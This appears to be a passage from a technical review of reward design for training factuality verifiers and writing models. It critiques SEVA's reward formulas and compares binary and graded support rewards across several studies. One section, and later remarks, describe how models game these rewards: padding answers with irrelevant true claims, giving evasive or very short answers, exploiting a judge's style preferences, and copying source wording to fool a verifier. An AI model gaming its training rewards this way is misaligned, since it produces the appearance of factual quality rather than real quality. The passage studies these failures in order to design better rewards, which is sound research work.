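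They say the term reflects the greater harm of confident errors, yet it adds more for a confident right answer than it subtracts for a confident wrong one. If the two weights were swapped, the expected reward would still be linear in *c*, so the best report would still be 0 or 1. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score would fix this. If *y* is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, the term −0.15(*c* − *y*)² is highest on average when *c* equals *q*.

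SEVA's printed examples have confidences of 0.85 and 0.92, so training evidently hadn't pushed every confidence to 1. These values may still reflect the numbers in GPT-4o-mini's examples. None of the published results compare SEVA's confidence with its accuracy.

### Why the binary reward failed

Yuan and colleagues blame the failure of the binary reward on "advantage collapse". If success is very rare or almost certain, most groups of eight outputs get identical rewards and the model has nothing to learn from. Their proof of this is right in the limit, but SEVA wasn't near the limit. They put its initial success rate at 37%, and the chance that eight independent outputs all fail or all succeed is then

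0.63⁸ + 0.37⁸ ≈ 2.5%.

The other 97.5% of groups would give a usable signal. The reported rates of invalid outputs and wrong labels imply a success rate of 47%, which makes groups with identical rewards even rarer. If the success rate were 5%, about two thirds of the groups would have identical rewards, and the paper's explanation would be convincing.

Their published advantages are also hard to reconcile with their formula. In a group with three successes, the formula gives each success an advantage of about +1.2 and each failure about −0.7. Even with seven successes, each success gets +0.35. Any group with mixed results must therefore contain an advantage of at least +0.35 and one of −0.35 or lower, yet they report a range of −0.15 to +0.12 at the start of the binary run. In the process run, the average reward starts at 1.01, but if 28% of outputs earned nothing, as they report, the average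 couldn't exceed 0.92 even if all the others earned the stated maximum of 1.28.

A mistake in the code or records could explain such figures. The binary run may really have failed, but the proof doesn't show why.

The process run suggests that binary signals can work once the format is right. After step 150, nearly every output earned about 0.70 for its form, so rewards differed mostly because of the label. For an unsupported claim, a complete and fully confident output earns 1.15 with the right label and 0.60 with the wrong one. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so these two rewards produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. In practice, rewards also varied with confidence and diagnosis, but the signal was still close to binary, and F1 continued to improve.

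The published comparison of weights omits an obvious test, which is to train the model first on the format alone and then with a binary reward for the label. F1 is 67.2, 69.0, 68.1 and 66.8 when format, alignment and reasoning together carry 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the weight. The comparison lists the binary reward as the 0% case, but the formula would still reward the diagnosis at 0%.

### False alarms and four rounds of retraining

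Reinforcement learning with the process reward made SEVA stricter. On ClearFacts, it accepted 25.4% of unsupported claims after training, down from 38.5%, but rejected 35.9% of supported claims, up from 31.8%. At these rates, more than a third of the claims it flags are actually supported.

Each false alarm comes with a diagnosis and a fix. In one case, the claim was that a policy was meant "to reduce emissions", and the source described a regulation aimed at lowering greenhouse gas output. SEVA labeled this scope inflation and suggested changing "emissions" to "greenhouse gas output". That edit would do little harm, but an agent that followed every suggestion would make many unnecessary changes.

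Yuan and colleagues trace the bias to the diagnosis score, which offers more ways to earn points on unsupported claims. The formula favors rejection, because a wrong rejection still earns 0.3 of the diagnosis score and a wrong acceptance earns none of it. But for a fully confident verifier that fills in every field, this only raises the best cutoff for accepting a claim from a 50% to a 52% chance that the claim is supported. That seems too small a shift to explain wrong rejections of 36% of supported claims, so much of the bias probably comes from elsewhere.

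Another experiment used SEVA's diagnoses in a four-round loop to try to improve a 7-billion-parameter version. The loop finds the error types on which the verifier does worst, generates new examples of them, and retrains the verifier. The first round only added rules to the prompt, and the next three used 1,122, 2,013 and 7,787 training examples. The table gives macro F1.

| Round | ClearFacts | FEVER | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Average |
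|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 65.2 | 90.7 | 68.8 | 57.1 | 70.5 |
| 1 | 64.5 | 90.2 | 69.9 | 57.7 | 70.6 |
| 2 | 66.5 | 92.3 | 58.6 | 68.0 | 71.4 |
| 3 | 65.2 | 91.9 | 55.0 | 71.4 | 70.9 |
| 4 | 65.1 | 92.2 | 56.4 | 72.0 | 71.4 |

The verifier gained 15 points on HaluEval (errors written by a language model) and lost 12 on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Yuan and colleagues think the new examples, which mostly altered names and numbers, made the verifier less strict about qualifiers. After the third round, it accepted the claim that carrots "significantly" improve night vision in healthy adults, although the source says they don't measurably improve it. This is the same kind of error as in the running example.

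The loop also failed at its apparent aim. Its examples targeted weaknesses of the kind found in ClearFacts, but the score there ended almost where it began. Without a comparison with randomly chosen examples, there is no evidence that the diagnoses helped.

The HaluEval figures also need caution because several capable verifiers did worse than chance on this set. Guessing would score about 50, but the 3B version scored 39.4, GPT-4o-mini 34.0 and the small MiniCheck 42.4. The researchers may have made a mistake in preparing the test.

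### Rewards for the model that writes

Developers can also use a verifier's output as the reward for the model that writes the claims. An early example is GopherCite, a question-answering model with 280 billion parameters that backs each answer with a word-for-word quote. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had people choose the better of two answers and mark whether each was plausible and supported by its quote.

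GopherCite's reward was a graded score, although Leung and colleagues describe it as a binary prediction of support. Menick and colleagues trained a reward model on about 33,000 comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. They also trained it to predict a yes-or-no label for "supported and plausible", but only as a secondary task. They separately penalized invalid output, such as an empty claim or a misquoted source.

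Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that people rated both supported and plausible from 50% to 61% on questions from Google searches, and from 36% to 46% on requests for explanations. Generating 64 answers with the model without reinforcement learning and keeping the one the reward model scored highest helped more, giving shares of 80% and 58%. The reward model's graded score also helped decide when not to answer. When GopherCite declined the 30% of search questions with the lowest scores, people rated more than 90% of its remaining answers both supported and plausible.

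GopherCite also shows that a reward for support doesn't guarantee true answers. On a set of TruthfulQA questions, people rated 59% of its answers supported and plausible, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull does, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Few pages state that Red Bull doesn't give people wings, so a model that must quote a source can support the false answer more easily than the true one.

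*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds a detailed reward entirely from binary verdicts. Its Llama 2 model gains 0.2 for each sentence that its citations support and loses 0.2 for each sentence they don't. It also gains or loses 0.2 for each citation, depending on whether the citation helps support its sentence, and for each key fact, depending on whether the answer includes it.

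The researchers compared two ways of delivering this reward. One gives the model points for a sentence or citation at the place where it occurs, and the other gives the same total at the end of the answer. Delivering the points in place gave better results on almost every measure. The advantage was larger when the researchers used the reward to select training examples than when they used it in reinforcement learning, but the selection methods also differed. One version chose among candidates after every sentence, while the other chose among 16 finished answers. The results therefore support rewarding the model at the place where it succeeded, but the experiment didn't test whether a sentence needs a graded reward rather than a binary one.

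*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) uses a similar mix for models that reason before they answer. It combines a binary reward for the final answer with a verdict on each sentence of the reasoning. This is meant to make training less erratic when right answers are rare.

A verifier can also help produce training examples. In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (2024), the verifier FenCE writes critiques as well as scores. The researchers use it to revise and score another model's answers, avoiding revisions that introduce little-known facts, and then train the other model to prefer the better versions. The method raised the factual accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 14.45% on FActScore, a measure based on atomic claims. That gain comes from the critiques, revisions and scores together, so it doesn't show how much the critiques contributed.

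### How models game factuality rewards

A model can satisfy a reward for support without writing better answers. The easiest method depends on how the reward combines the verdicts.

If the reward is a sum over sentences, longer answers can score higher. When a sentence adds 0.2 if it passes and subtracts 0.2 if it fails, any sentence with more than a 50% chance of passing raises the expected total, even if it is irrelevant. If the reward is the share of claims that pass, the model can raise it by writing only a few safe claims or by adding obviously true ones. An answer with 6 correct claims out of 10 scores 60%, and adding 10 obviously true claims raises this to 80%.

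Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw this happen. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about him, and then supplied many correct facts about immigration law. To prevent such answers, they designed a reward with three parts:

*F* / (*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*B*.

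*T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* is the number that pass the check. *B* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights of detail and overall quality. The extra 1 in the first denominator gives longer answers a slight advantage. If every claim passes, that fraction is 0.5 for an answer with one claim and 0.91 for an answer with ten.

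The next table shows the effect of each part on a model with 8 billion parameters, averaged over six test sets. The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o chose over the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
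| Accuracy and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained with the reward for accuracy and detail had the highest share of supported claims but the lowest win rate. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have picked that model. Adding a binary judgment of overall quality to the reward lowered accuracy by a few points and largely corrected the low win rate.

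Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different judge models in training and in the final evaluation, so the gains are less likely to reflect one model's quirks. But both stages extracted and checked claims with versions of the same method, VeriScore, and no people rated the answers.

A reward for coverage can fail in the opposite way. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) deals with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of points a good answer should contain. Models learned to exploit these rewards too, because they don't penalise whatever else the answer contains. The proposed remedy, FORK, adds a score for whether each unit of the answer is both necessary and factually correct. The necessity test addresses a weakness of support verifiers, which pass any number of true but useless sentences.

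### A direct comparison of binary and graded rewards

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) compared a binary reward with graded ones for the writing model. The binary reward is 0 if any part of an answer contradicts the documents retrieved for it, and 1 otherwise. VeriScore, a graded reward, is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents support. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, which Yuan and colleagues also used for SEVA. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval is a test of general helpfulness, judged by a language model.

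| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality, rated 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The binary reward led to the fewest errors and almost no loss of helpfulness. In biographies, the model mostly dropped wrong claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

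This result contradicts the general principle that Yuan and colleagues draw from SEVA, that the reward must be as detailed as the output. A biography with 30 claims can be wrong in many places, yet one binary reward per answer was enough to improve it.

The binary reward differs from VeriScore in more than the number of values, however. It looks for contradictions and not for support, so a claim that the documents don't mention passes. It also applies to the whole answer at once. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested three variants to separate these effects:

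- They had the same model that gives the binary verdict rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10 instead. The writing model learned to exploit this judge's preference for certain styles.
- They turned VeriScore into a binary reward with a threshold of 50%. The writing model's general performance still declined.
- They counted the share of claims without a contradiction. The writing model produced correct but less relevant statements.

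The first variant is the fairest test of a binary reward against a graded one, and the binary reward did better. The second shows that making the reward binary isn't enough on its own. With a threshold of 50%, an answer can still pass with half its claims wrong, so padding can help a bad answer pass, which it can't do under a rule that rejects any contradiction.

The comparison may overstate the damage from training with VeriScore. Chen, Asai and colleagues intended to stop training when a model's score fell by more than 10% on any test of general ability, but the VeriScore model's score had fallen by 23% on AlpacaEval. An earlier version of that model might have been more helpful, though probably also less accurate.

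The strict binary reward has its own weakness. It favors short answers, which have fewer chances to fail. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

The same penalty keeps the model from answering "I don't know" to every question, which would always earn the full reward because that answer contradicts nothing. After training, the model declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%, so it was mostly declining questions it would have gotten wrong.

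### How the verifier's errors shape the writer

A writing model can still learn from an inaccurate verifier if the verifier's errors are random, though more slowly, because supported claims still get higher rewards on average than unsupported ones. The harmful errors are those the model can learn to cause, for example by copying the source's wording around an unsupported detail.

The balance between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections also matters. Leung and colleagues warn that training would reinforce this bias, although they tested judges, not models trained with them. The judges' error rates can be combined with the reward of ±0.2 per sentence that Huang, Hu and colleagues used.

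| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for a supported sentence | +0.13 | +0.01 |
| Average reward for an unsupported sentence | −0.14 | −0.19 |
| Chance of support above which writing a sentence pays | 53% | 94% |

GPT-OSS-120B rejects so many good citations that even a supported sentence earns almost no reward. A model trained with it would learn to leave out nearly everything it wasn't sure of, while one trained with GPT-5.4-mini would include sentences that are only slightly more likely than not to be supported. With the penalties from the earlier example (10 for keeping an unsupported claim and 2 for deleting a supported one), a model should include a sentence only if it is at least 83% likely to be supported. Neither judge's rewards would produce that cut-off.

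A developer can correct this without a graded verdict by changing the points. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, adding 0.2 points for each accepted sentence and subtracting about 0.48 for each rejected one would move the cut-off to 83%. This works only while the judge's error rates stay the same, and they may change as the writing model learns what the judge accepts.
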